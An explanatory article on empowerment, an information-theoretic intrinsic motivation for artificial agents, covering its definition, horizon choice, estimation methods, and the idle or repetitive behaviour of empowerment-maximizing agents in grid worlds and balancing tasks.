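# How agents that maximize their own empowerment go wrong

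## What empowerment is and how an agent maximizes it

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what it will later observe. An agent is anything that senses and acts in steps, such as a robot, an animal, a character in a computer game, or a dot on a grid. Empowerment is high where different actions reliably lead to many different observations, and zero where the agent will observe the same thing whatever it does. Researchers in artificial life and machine learning program agents to move toward states of higher empowerment and give them no other goal. Such agents have balanced poles and kept away from predators with no reward for doing either.

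The same rule also produces behavior that serves no purpose an observer would recognize, mostly because of how empowerment is defined.

### Why anyone wanted such a measure

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv criticized utility functions, the formulas that rank situations for an adaptive system, because a designer has to write and tune a new one for each system and task. They looked for something more general and noticed that several things people and animals strive for give them more options. Money lets a person do more things, and high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. Good players of the board game Othello seek "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Someone who does not yet know what to do can follow a rule of thumb: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

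Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also had a biological motive. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, they argued that death is too sparse a signal for evolution to teach a species how to behave in every situation. An animal would do better with a local signal, worked out from its own senses and movements, that marks some situations as better than others before anything goes wrong.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the idea with a corkscrew in *Empowerment*, the standard introduction to the subject. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without simulating their whole lives with and without it. Empowerment is meant to formalize this kind of preparedness. The hope is that a drive not tied to any task will lead artificial agents to behave in ways that help with many tasks later. Salge and colleagues present this as a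 hypothesis and do not consider the evidence conclusive.

### Control as communication

At each time step, the agent reads its sensor and takes an action, the world changes, and the sensor then picks up something about the world's new state. Klyubin and colleagues treated this loop as a communication line. The agent's actions are the message, the world is the line that carries it, and the agent's later sensor reading is what is received. The agent's amount of control is then the amount of the message that gets through, which can be measured with three tools from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory.

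Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off, and presses each half the time. An observer who does not know which button the agent pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and an observer who knows has none, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. Cutting the wires reduces it to 0. If the lamp instead does the opposite of what the button commands one time in ten, knowing the button leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

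Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities achieves:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

If the agent has a third button that also turns the lamp on, pressing all three equally often leaves the lamp on two thirds of the time, and the mutual information between button and lamp is 0.92 bits. If the agent instead presses "off" half the time and splits the other half between the two "on" buttons, the mutual information rises to 1 bit. A lamp with two states can carry no more than that, so the capacity is 1 bit. The capacity depends on how the buttons are wired to the lamp, not on how often the agent presses each one.

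Empowerment is the capacity of the line that runs from the agent's actions to its later sensor reading. For a horizon of n steps, starting in state s, the definition is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; S after n steps | s)

The agent picks a sequence of n actions in advance, carries it out without observing anything along the way, and reads the sensor at the end. Salge and colleagues use this "open-loop" form because it lets them treat each sequence as a single action. Some authors instead let later actions depend on what the agent has observed so far. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) does this and also counts the whole path of states rather than only the last one. Empowerment under this version is never lower than under the original.

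The formula measures the effect of the whole action sequence, which can be greater than the sum of the effects of its individual actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes a world with two buttons, 0 and 1, and two steps. The screen shows 0 until the end, then shows 1 if the two presses were different and 0 if they were the same. If the agent chooses its presses at random, neither press alone has a detectable effect on the next screen, so the one-step quantities add up to zero. But the two presses together determine the last screen, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

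### Counting outcomes

In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result, the formula becomes a count. Knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that on paper, by giving less weight to sequences that share an end point with others. What remains is

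Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach in n steps)

For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and its sensor reports its position. In the open, the four moves lead to four different cells, so the agent's one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. The four moves then have only three outcomes, the two neighboring cells and the corner itself, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

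In one step, an agent next to a single wall can move to three neighboring cells or bump into the wall and stay put, so its empowerment is 2 bits, the same as on open floor. Klyubin and colleagues gave their agent a fifth action, doing nothing, which raises empowerment on open floor to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits but leaves it at 2 bits next to the wall. Over n steps, their agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells of an open grid, which is 13 cells for two steps and 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, for five.

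There is a ceiling. The sensor reading cannot carry more information about the actions than the actions contain. With |A| actions there are |A|ⁿ sequences of length n, and the entropy of a choice among them is at most log₂ |A|ⁿ. Therefore

Eₙ(s) ≤ n · log₂ |A|

With four moves and two steps, an agent has sixteen possible sequences, so its empowerment is at most 4 bits. On the open grid, those sequences lead to only nine cells, because some end in the same place, as north-then-east and east-then-north do. Empowerment there is 3.17 bits. An agent reaches the 4-bit maximum only if every sequence ends in a different observation. Empowerment also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of readings the agent's sensor can give.

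### The decision rule

A score for states does not yet tell an agent what to do. The usual rule is greedy. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, have their agent consider each available action, estimate the empowerment of the state that action would lead to, and take the action with the highest estimate. The agent breaks ties at random. Where an action can have several results, Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, average over them:

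a* = the action a that maximizes the expected value of E(next state)

Suppose a one-step empowerment maximizer with four moves starts in the corner of a large empty room. Two of its moves lead to wall cells worth 2 bits, and the other two leave it in the corner, which is worth 1.58 bits, so it steps out along a wall. Every cell except the corners is also worth 2 bits, so the agent then moves around the room at random, never stepping back into a corner. With a longer horizon, the walls affect the value of cells further away, which changes the agent's behavior.

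Under this rule, the agent compares only the states it can reach in one move, even if it calculates their empowerment over a longer horizon. It can therefore get stuck. Salge and colleagues describe states in which every action lowers empowerment, so the agent stays idle even though a much better state is a few steps away. Mohamed and Rezende mention the alternative of treating empowerment as a reward and using a standard planning method to maximize its long-run sum. Such an agent would accept a temporary drop in empowerment to reach a better state, but its goal would still be to maximize empowerment.

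### Options held and options used

The maximum in the definition is taken over everything the agent could do, regardless of what it will do. A crossroads therefore gets the same score whether the agent stands there all day or uses every road. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximizing distribution "a device for scoring the state", and Mohamed and Rezende likewise distinguish it from the policy the agent follows. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the distinction as one between possibility and actual reward.

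An agent in a hub with four doors can stay where it is or go through any door into a different sealed room, from which it can't return. The hub has five possible outcomes, so the agent's empowerment there is 2.32 bits. Each sealed room has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment there would be zero. A greedy agent therefore stays in the hub at every step. Nearly all of the hub's empowerment comes from rooms the agent will never enter. Bricking up the doors would reduce its empowerment to zero without changing its behavior.

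Waiting at the hub is sensible if a task that requires one particular room might arrive tomorrow, which was the idea behind the corkscrew example. But the agent has no representation of a task and no point at which it stops preparing. The rule doesn't reward the agent for using an option, and it penalizes the agent when using the option is irreversible.

Several authors use separate terms for the control an agent could have and the control it exercises. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the classical quantity "potential empowerment". *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle, the control it believes it has, and the control it can actually exercise. It observes that an agent that starts pursuing an objective narrows its range of actions and loses empowerment in the third sense. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song,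 Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) define effective empowerment as the mutual information between the agent's action and a later state, under the policy the agent follows, averaged over the states it meets. This definition does not maximize over action distributions. Over the same horizon, effective empowerment in a state can never exceed the capacity, as Belikov shows for a single step.

Effective empowerment can be zero even when potential empowerment is positive. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has no uncertainty in its actions there, so its actions carry no information. The agent in the hub, for example, has a potential empowerment of 2.32 bits and an effective empowerment of zero.

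"Empowerment maximization" therefore covers two kinds of agent, and Belikov uses the term for both. Some, like the greedy agent, seek out states with high capacity. Others learn from a reward based on the mutual information their own behavior produces, and these do gain by varying their actions, as long as the results stay predictable. An agent trained in the second way would have a reason to keep flipping a set of reversible switches rather than freeze in front of them.

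### What the designer decides

Empowerment is defined without a goal, and its inventors called it universal, but the designer must choose which actions count, which sensor readings count, and how far ahead to look before it can be computed. In the grid above, for example, adding a fifth action was enough to make empowerment differ between wall cells and open floor.

An agent's empowerment depends on what its sensors report as well as on what it can do. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in an open grid and computed five-step empowerment. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 near it, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the sensor didn't report the box's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box. When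 the box was too heavy to move, sensing it made no difference, and empowerment dipped slightly around it because it blocked the agent's way.

So a designer can steer the agent by choosing what it senses, and much of what looks like the agent's own preference comes from that choice. Salge and colleagues recommend a position sensor for an agent whose empowerment should depend on where it can go. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the choice in the formula as a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. A bad choice can make empowerment useless for comparing states. If the sensor records every action the agent has taken, every action sequence produces a different reading, so every state has the maximum empowerment, n · log₂ |A|, and the agent has no basis for preferring one to another.

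### Estimates

Empowerment can be computed exactly only in small worlds. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with a guess at the best action probabilities and improves it over repeated rounds. To do this, it has to go through every possible action sequence. Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences. The block-building agent in the 2014 paper by Salge and colleagues has twelve actions and a horizon of fifteen steps, which makes about 15 quadrillion sequences.

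Salge and colleagues instead used sampling. Their program tries 1,000 random sequences, counts the different places where they end, and takes the logarithm. This tends to underestimate empowerment because it misses outcomes that few sequences reach. One of their test cases has ten possible outcomes, one with a probability of 91 percent and nine with a probability of 1 percent each. By their formula, 100 samples find between six and seven of the ten on average, which gives an estimate of about 2.7 bits, compared with a true value of 3.32. An agent that relies on such estimates favors outcomes it can reach in many ways. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage, since such outcomes are harder to lose.

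Mohamed and Rezende replaced counting with learning. They write the mutual information as H(A) − H(A | S), the uncertainty about the actions minus what remains once one has seen the result. They then train a neural network q to guess, from the starting state and the end state, which actions the agent took. The network's guesses cannot beat the true probabilities on average, so

I(A; S | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | S, s)

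The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound, and it becomes exact when the network guesses the move as well as possible. In the corner cell, with all four moves equally likely, the uncertainty about the move is 2 bits. A perfect guesser identifies the two real moves every time but can't distinguish a bump into one wall from a bump into the other. Bumps happen half the time and each leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the bound is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Making each bump half as likely as each real move raises the bound to the true empowerment, 1.58 bits.

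In test worlds with at most 400 states, the learned values peaked in the same places as the exact ones, which is what matters for an agent that only compares states. Larger worlds have no exact values to check against, and the bound may be tight in one state and loose in another. A greedy agent could then prefer a state where the bound is tight to a better one where it is loose. Some strange behavior may therefore come from errors in the estimate rather than from empowerment itself.

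### What counts as a pathology

Klyubin and colleagues, who invented empowerment, knew that it doesn't measure usefulness. In their companion paper of 2005, they imagine an animal that lives in complete darkness. If evolution selected for empowerment and eyes took resources to maintain, the animal would lose its eyes. But if it could produce a flash that its eyes could see, it would keep both its eyes and the ability to flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

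Whether this is a defect depends on what we want from the agent. "Pathology" here means behavior that scores well on empowerment but badly on a stated external standard, such as food eaten, a task completed, or the options left to other agents. The standard has to be external because the empowerment formula contains no goal. (POWER, a later measure, differs on this point because it averages over many possible goals.) The agent in the hub follows its own rule correctly and fails only by a standard that requires it to use the rooms.

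In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues give the main reason not to use empowerment: an agent that maximizes it will not seek out the state somebody wants if that state is not highly empowered. The original proposal's slogan, however, begins with "Everything else being equal," which suits a tie-breaker or a stopgap until the agent has a task. A pathology in an agent with no other goal is not automatically an objection to that more modest use.

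## A maze and a corridor measured at different horizons

Changing the horizon n, the number of steps ahead that the empowerment calculation covers, can make an agent head for a different place even if its body, sensor and decision rule stay the same.

### The maze

Klyubin and colleagues compared empowerment at several horizons in a 10-by-10 maze with walls between some cells. The agent could step to an adjacent cell or stay where it was, and its sensor reported its position. Moves were deterministic, so n-step empowerment was the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could reach within n moves. They mapped these scores but did not run an agent through the maze.

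With n = 1, the scores ran from 1 to 2.32 bits. In a dead end the agent can only stay or step back out, so it has two outcomes, or 1 bit. A cell open on all four sides has five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. At this horizon, a crossing in a remote corner of the maze scores the same as a crossing in the middle.

With n = 10, the scores ran from 4.50 bits, where the agent could reach about 23 of the 100 cells, to 6.41 bits, where it could reach about 85. The best cells were now roughly those with the shortest average route to all the others. So a one-step agent would accept any junction, while a ten-step agent would favor a central one.

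The gap between the best and worst cells widened from 1.32 bits at one step to 2.12 at two, then narrowed to 2.06 at five and 1.91 at ten. Once the horizon n is as long as the longest route in the maze, every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits.

### Eleven cells in a row

A corridor makes the effect easy to check by hand. Suppose it has 11 cells and the agent can go left, go right or stay. Walking into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. These are the scores in bits:

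| Horizon n | End cell | Cell next to an end | Center cell | Cells tied for the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.81 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 2.81 | 3.46 | 1 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 9 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 11 |

With n = 1, a greedy agent leaves an end cell as soon as it can and then wanders at random among the nine inner cells. With n = 5, it walks to the center and stays there, because the cells on either side score only 3.32 bits. With n = 10, it wanders over the whole corridor, including the ends. An observer would have trouble telling the one-step agent from the ten-step agent, although the center scores no higher than its neighbors for different reasons: one step is too short a horizon, and ten steps is too long.

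Whether ten steps is a long horizon depends on the world. In a corridor with an odd number L of cells, a single cell scores highest at a horizon of n = (L − 1)/2 steps, and all cells tie from n = L − 1 onward. In a corridor of 1,001 cells, a ten-step horizon leaves 981 cells tied for the highest score, because an agent starting from any of them can move ten steps in either direction without being blocked by an end wall.

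Closeness centrality, a standard measure of how central a node is in a network, needs no horizon. It is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of the distances to them. In the corridor it is 10/30 = 0.33 at the center and 10/55 = 0.18 at an end, and it ranks the cells in the same order as five-step empowerment does. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), found a strong correlation between the two measures in two larger worlds when n was suitable. Empowerment requires a map of only the part of the network within n steps, whereas centrality requires the whole map, but someone has to choose n.

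### Effects that come too late to count

One of those worlds was the open grid with the pushable box. Anthony and colleagues computed empowerment over 3, 5 and 7 steps for positions up to 30 steps from the box. Empowerment was the same at every position from which the agent couldn't reach the box within the horizon, and rose only where it could. A longer horizon let the agent detect the box from farther away. Beyond that distance, a greedy agent has no reason to walk toward the box, however much control it would gain there. The same limit makes the block-building agent of Salge and colleagues react late to spreading lava.

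How far a horizon reaches also depends on how much the agent can do in a step. Klyubin and colleagues' companion paper describes an agent whose sensor gave one of 16 bearings to a signal source, which capped its empowerment at 4 bits. An evolutionary program searched for the set of moves with the highest four-step empowerment at each of six starting points. The best sets reached 4 bits from the three starts nearer the source, but only 2.81 bits from the three that were at least 20 cells away. No move covered more than four cells in either direction, so from those farther starts the agent could not get around to the far side of the source in time. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, all six starts tied at the sensor's maximum of 4 bits, although the horizon was still four steps.

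Things other than distance can also delay control. In Belikov's two-button world, the agent presses a button twice, and only the last screen shows whether the two presses differed. The one-step values add up to 0 bits, although two-step empowerment is 1 bit. The presses contain 2 bits of information, but only 1 bit reaches the screen because it doesn't show which button was pressed first.

One-step empowerment is zero at the second press only because the first press is random and the agent knows only what the screen shows. An agent that remembers its first press, or always makes the same one, has one bit of control at the second press. But even this agent has a one-step empowerment of zero at the start.

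The example extends to any delay. If the screen stays at 0 until the k-th press and then shows whether the agent pressed button 1 an odd number of times, the starting state scores zero at every horizon shorter than k.

### When everything is within reach

The other world in Anthony and colleagues' 2008 paper was a network of 400,000 nodes with a few highly connected hubs. They added nodes one at a time and linked each to three existing ones, favoring those that already had many links. Such networks have short routes between almost any two nodes. Empowerment over only two or three steps picked out the most central nodes well. As they raised the horizon n toward seven, the scores hit a ceiling and the central nodes became hard to tell apart. They call a world "boring" if an agent can do anything from any position in it.

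This flattening happens only if the agent can return from wherever it goes. At every horizon, the hub with four doors to sealed rooms scores 2.32 bits and each room scores zero.

If the agent can always return, indifference between starting cells can be reasonable. If it will have ten steps' notice before it must be in some cell of the corridor, every starting cell is equally good. If it will have five, the center is the only cell from which it can be sure to arrive on time. The ten-step score doesn't account for how many steps the journey takes or the possibility that the agent will have to arrive sooner.

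A longer horizon can also change an agent's choice well before the scores flatten. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (2014), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv put a player in a room whose only doorway was blocked by a box, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. The player had no goal and had to pick two four-step action sequences, which the program rated by how much control the player would have over the following m steps. The researchers expected most people to clear the doorway if told that an unknown task would follow.

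With m = 3, the player pushed the box to one side of the door or into the doorway in 95.3 percent of 1,000 runs. With m = 5, which gave it two more steps of foresight, it usually no longer pushed the box to one side. Standing below the untouched box, from where it could still push it either way, offered 38 outcomes (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the door. The player therefore kept the option of opening the door instead of using it. If the same comparison held at its next decision, it would leave the box alone again.

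### The cost of a longer look

Every extra step multiplies the number of action sequences. The corridor has only 11 cells, but three actions over ten steps make 59,049 sequences. An agent that can't try them all has to sample, and the sampling error changes with the horizon.

Suppose the agent estimates its ten-step empowerment in the corridor from 1,000 random sequences, the number that Salge and colleagues used in their block world. From one end, only one of the 59,049 possible sequences reaches the other end, so the sample has less than a 2 percent chance of including it. The agent finds about nine of the 11 cells on average and estimates its empowerment at roughly 3.1 bits. From the center, it finds all 11 almost every time and gets the correct 3.46 bits. The estimates favor the center, although the exact scores are all equal. The error happens to be useful in this corridor, but the exact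 formula alone can't predict a sampling agent's behavior.

*Impoverished Empowerment* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2009) proposed a different shortcut, which was to give the agent a limited memory for action sequences. The program first computes empowerment over a few steps, usually fewer than six. It then groups sequences with similar outcomes, keeps one from each group and extends only those. To build sequences of 15 steps from four actions, it worked in three rounds of five steps and kept 16 sequences each time. This reduced the search from 4¹⁵ sequences, about a billion, to 33,792. The surviving sequences took the agent far out in all four compass directions and to more than half of the eight corner points further out.

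The method has its own bias toward end points that are hard to reach. In a small test with 64 three-step sequences and 16 possible end points, a limit of 16 sequences kept one route to each end point. With a limit of 12, the method dropped the four end points that were easiest to reach. When limited to four sequences out of 4,096, it kept end points that only one route reached. Random sampling, another shortcut for estimating the same quantity, has the opposite bias and tends to miss such end points.

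Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that they stopped using empowerment to score states and used it instead to select useful patterns of action. Empowerment computed under the memory limit would score states poorly anyway. An agent limited to four action sequences can have at most 2 bits of empowerment, and at n = 3 even an end cell of the corridor offers four outcomes. All 11 cells would therefore tie at 2 bits, while full three-step empowerment still separates the ends from the center.

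A milder version keeps one sequence for each state the agent can reach. In deterministic worlds this loses nothing and can save a lot of computation. One box puzzle in the 2014 paper by Anthony and colleagues had 268 million sequences of 14 steps, which led to only 229 states. The saving shrinks when the number of reachable states also grows rapidly, and the method does not help decide how many steps to look ahead.

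### Looking ahead and planning ahead

The horizon n is used to calculate each state's score, but it doesn't affect how far ahead the agent compares scores. The greedy agent compares only the states one move away, whatever the horizon. Increasing n can change where the local peaks are, but the agent still won't cross a dip between them.

Planning further ahead does not make up for a short horizon either. Suppose the agent in the corridor treats one-step empowerment as a reward and maximizes the sum over all future steps, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. It can collect 1.58 bits at every step by staying in any inner cell, for a discounted total of 15.85. All nine inner cells are equally good, as they were for the greedy agent with n = 1.

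The result is different if the reward is the control the agent exercises, which is the form Belikov gives for learning agents. Such an agent has to vary its moves to earn anything, and near an end its moves sometimes take it to the wall, where it can produce fewer distinct results. Over ten steps without discounting, the most it can earn is the logarithm of the number of distinct paths, which is 14.08 bits from an end and 15.79 from the center. Trajectory empowerment, which counts the whole path instead of the last state, gives the same two numbers. Both measures therefore still favor the center at a horizon where ordinary empowerment does not, but they do so by counting every path separately, even when two paths end in the same cell. In the two-button world, an agent that presses at random and observes only the screen still earns nothing at any discount.

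In a simplified Pac-Man game, three ghosts hunted the player, whose score was the number of steps it survived. Anthony and colleagues separately varied the number of steps the player planned, n, and the number of further steps, m, over which the program rated the player's control after the plan. With m = 0, raising n from one to four gave the player more possible end points but did not improve survival. Being caught at the end of a plan counted as an outcome like any other, so the player did not try to avoid the ghosts. Survival improved with m = 1, and improved further as m grew, because the player then took into account the control it would still have after its plan.

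### Learned and blended horizons

Learned estimators avoid listing every sequence, but they also have trouble with long horizons. A network like Mohamed and Rezende's, which predicts the agent's actions, has to predict them jointly when there are several steps. In the two-button world, a network that predicts each press separately gives every pair of presses a probability of one quarter, so its estimate is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If it predicts the second press based on the first, it can assign one half to each of the two pairs that fit the screen, and the estimate rises to the correct 1 bit.

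Another approach, InfoNCE, trains a network to pick the true outcome from a batch of N candidates. Belikov gives its estimate as log N minus the network's error, so it can never exceed log N, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. At long horizons, states whose true values are far above 8 bits can all get nearly the same estimate, and the landscape flattens again, this time because of the estimator's limit. Belikov also warns against drawing the wrong candidates from unrelated starting states. The network can then score well by predicting the outcome from the starting state alone, and an agent trained on this reward may settle into a few states that are easy to predict.

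Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, generalize empowerment by splitting the horizon into separate periods for acting, waiting and observing. For a lever with a ten-step delay, the calculation can then use one action and a long wait instead of searching through all ten-step sequences. To make the calculation tractable, they assume that the agent's actions are small enough for their effects to be nearly linear. A controller built this way balanced inverted pendulums with no external reward. However, the designer has to choose the length of each period rather than a single horizon.

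Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, observe that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions. They suggest maximizing empowerment at several scales at once, but do not test this. In the corridor, averaging the scores for n = 1 to 10 restores a single best cell, the center. But the center scores only 0.014 bits higher than its neighbors, because their scores differ at just one of the ten horizons, so even a small estimation error would erase the advantage. The designer also has to choose a weight for each horizon.

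### Is there a rule for choosing n?

No principled rule for choosing the horizon n has emerged. The closest is a rule of thumb from the 2008 paper by Anthony and colleagues, which is to start with the lowest possible n and raise it if the agent finds no degrees of freedom. They left the choice of a starting value in an unknown world to future work.

If the rule means raising n until the available moves differ in score, it works well in the corridor. Next to an end, n = 1 is enough to steer the agent away from the wall. Further in, the agent has to raise n to find a difference, and that difference always rules out a step outward. If the agent breaks ties at random, it drifts to the center and stops. But because it stops raising n at the first difference it finds, an agent next to a wall would stay at n = 1 and never discover a lever that takes ten steps to work.

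By 2014, Anthony and colleagues considered the choice of horizon, n, critical and doubted that one fixed value would suit most worlds, since different parts of a world can need different horizons. Their second horizon, m, was meant to reduce this problem, but the blocked doorway shows that the player's behavior depends on m too. Salge and colleagues also note that several choices in applying empowerment affect the outcome. Turner and colleagues, who devised POWER, object that the horizon is arbitrary.

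No single value of n works in every environment. For any n, every cell of a corridor with n + 1 cells gets the same score, and a button that takes n + 1 steps to have an effect gets no credit. A designer who knows how much notice the agent will have before a task arrives could set n to match, as with the five or ten steps' notice in the corridor, but empowerment was supposed to be usable without knowledge of the agent's future tasks.

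## Four rooms with food, where the agent shuttles between two spots

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) describes how an empowerment-maximizing agent behaves over a long time, which the cell scores in the maze and the corridor don't show. The agent was in a small world where it could eat or starve, and it went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food in the corner.

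### The arena and the agent

In a study published in *Nature Communications* in July 2024, the arena has four rooms of 5 by 5 cells. A one-cell opening in the middle of each shared wall connects neighboring rooms, bringing the total to 104 cells. Each room has food in the corner farthest from its openings. The agent can step to any of the eight cells around it or stay put, which gives it nine actions.

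The agent also has an energy store that holds up to 100 units. Every step uses one unit, and standing on food adds a fixed amount. At zero, the agent dies and can never move again. The state is the agent's position and energy, so 104 positions and 101 energy levels give 10,504 states. Every move has exactly one result.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent a horizon of five steps, which let it take neighboring rooms into account while keeping the computation manageable. With nine actions, there are already 59,049 possible five-step sequences. The agent followed the usual greedy rule and started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy.

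The agent preferred places from which it could reach many different states, such as the middle of a room. It kept alternating between one such place and the food, which it went to when its energy ran low. The published map shows that it visited only a small part of the arena. The map comes from a single starting point, which was already the kind of place the agent preferred, so it doesn't show how far the agent would travel from a less favorable start.

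### Why it stays where it is

The effect is easiest to see in one closed room without food, at a horizon of two steps. From the center, the agent can reach all 25 cells, so its empowerment is 4.64 bits. It can reach 20 cells (4.32 bits) from a cell directly beside the center, 16 (4 bits) from a cell diagonal to the center, and 9 (3.17 bits) from a corner. A greedy agent therefore walks to the center from anywhere in the room.

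Once the agent reaches the center, it compares nine next states. The other eight score lower, so it stays, and it keeps staying because nothing changes between steps. As in the hub with four doors, the agent gets credit for places it never visits. The rule doesn't account for how long the agent has stood still or which cells it has never seen. Even a farsighted agent that maximized its total empowerment over time would walk to the center and stop.

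Low energy makes the agent move. A dead agent has only one possible future, so its empowerment is zero. Starvation affects the five-step calculation only when fewer than five units of energy remain, because some action sequences then end early. Food is two diagonal moves from the middle of the room, so an agent there can still reach it. After the agent eats, starvation is again beyond the five-step horizon, and the food no longer attracts it for that reason. An agent waiting in one of the openings, five moves from the nearest food, would starve, because by the time starvation affected the calculation, it would have too little energy left to reach the food.

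In the real arena, the agent settled in the middle of a room, possibly because its state includes energy as well as position. Five steps are enough to cross a room, so without openings and food all 25 cells would tie. If only positions counted, the openings would score highest, because an agent standing in one can reach every cell of both adjoining rooms, more than 50 in all, while an agent in the middle of a room can reach fewer than 50. When energy also counts, a path that passes over the food ends in a different state from one that avoids it, even if both end in the same cell. This raises the score in the middle of the room but not in the openings, which are too far from the food. Where the agent idles thus depends on the horizon and on what the state includes. It will idle somewhere whenever one state scores higher than all those around it and the score stays the same.

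### Poles, bicycles and handstands

In some tasks, the designer wants the agent to go to one state and stay there. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) simulated a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. An agent that greedily maximized three-step empowerment, with no reward for being upright, swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced until the 20-second run ended. Jung and colleagues also computed the optimal behavior for the explicit goal of reaching the upright position as fast as possible and staying there, and it looked nearly the same as the empowerment-maximizing agent's behavior.

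A hanging pendulum tends to return to the bottom after a small push, so different pushes have similar results. Near the top, a small push to the left or right grows into a fall in that direction, so the same weak motor can produce very different results. Tiomkin and colleagues showed mathematically that when actions are small, empowerment depends on how sensitive the system's future is to those actions. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation* (2020) notes that empowerment maximizers in several earlier studies converged to unstable balance points like this one, and that holding a system at such a point is a standard task in control engineering.

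Jung and colleagues got similar results in two harder simulations. In one, the agent kept a bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles. A fallen bicycle stays down whatever the agent does, so the agent then has zero empowerment. In the other, a gymnast-like, two-link robot with a motor only at the hips swung itself up into a handstand. It had help from one of its three actions, "balance", which Jung and colleagues had built specifically for the handstand using a standard control method.

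They also chose the horizon and the amount of simulated noise by trial and error. Without noise, nearly every action sequence in a continuous world ends in a slightly different state, so all states tie at the maximum empowerment. If there is too much noise, the outcomes overlap and the agent can't tell its actions apart.

In a further test, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moved while controlling it. It settled into steady behavior after 3 episodes of 500 steps. R-MAX, a learning algorithm that also had to learn an explicit cost function, took 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. The comparison was uneven because the empowerment agent used a smoother model of the pendulum that could generalize from a few observations. Once both had settled, R-MAX did somewhat better by the cost function, which the empowerment agent had never used.

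Jung and colleagues point out that the method would fail if someone wanted the pendulum held at an oblique angle. They consider that an unnatural request when nothing else is specified, and describe their chosen tasks as survival tasks, in which the agent has to avoid states where it can no longer act. When the goal could be anywhere, such as any cell in a maze, they argue that the center is the best guess about where to wait, and compare this to a goalkeeper standing in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick. The agent in the four rooms differs from a goalkeeper, who dives once the ball is on its way, because it has no task that could ever give it a reason to leave the middle.

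Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested balancing, with a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. A run ended when the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of the track. They used three-step empowerment and held each action for ten time steps, so the agent looked 0.6 seconds ahead. The agent kept the pole nearly upright with constant small corrections, and its path was highly predictable. An agent that earned one point for every step it stayed alive behaved much the same way, because upright is the position farthest from a fall.

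This is a success for an engineer who wants a balanced pole. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count it as a drawback because they want varied behavior, and the permitted angles allow much more of it.

### An agent rewarded for moving

Their alternative is the maximum occupancy agent, which tries to go through as wide a variety of actions and states as possible over its whole future. At each step it earns

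reward = α · H(A | s) + β · H(S′ | s, a)

The first term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s. The second is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen an action. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms, and a discount factor γ, usually 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. In most of the experiments α was 1 and β was 0, so the agent received reward only for being unpredictable in its own actions.

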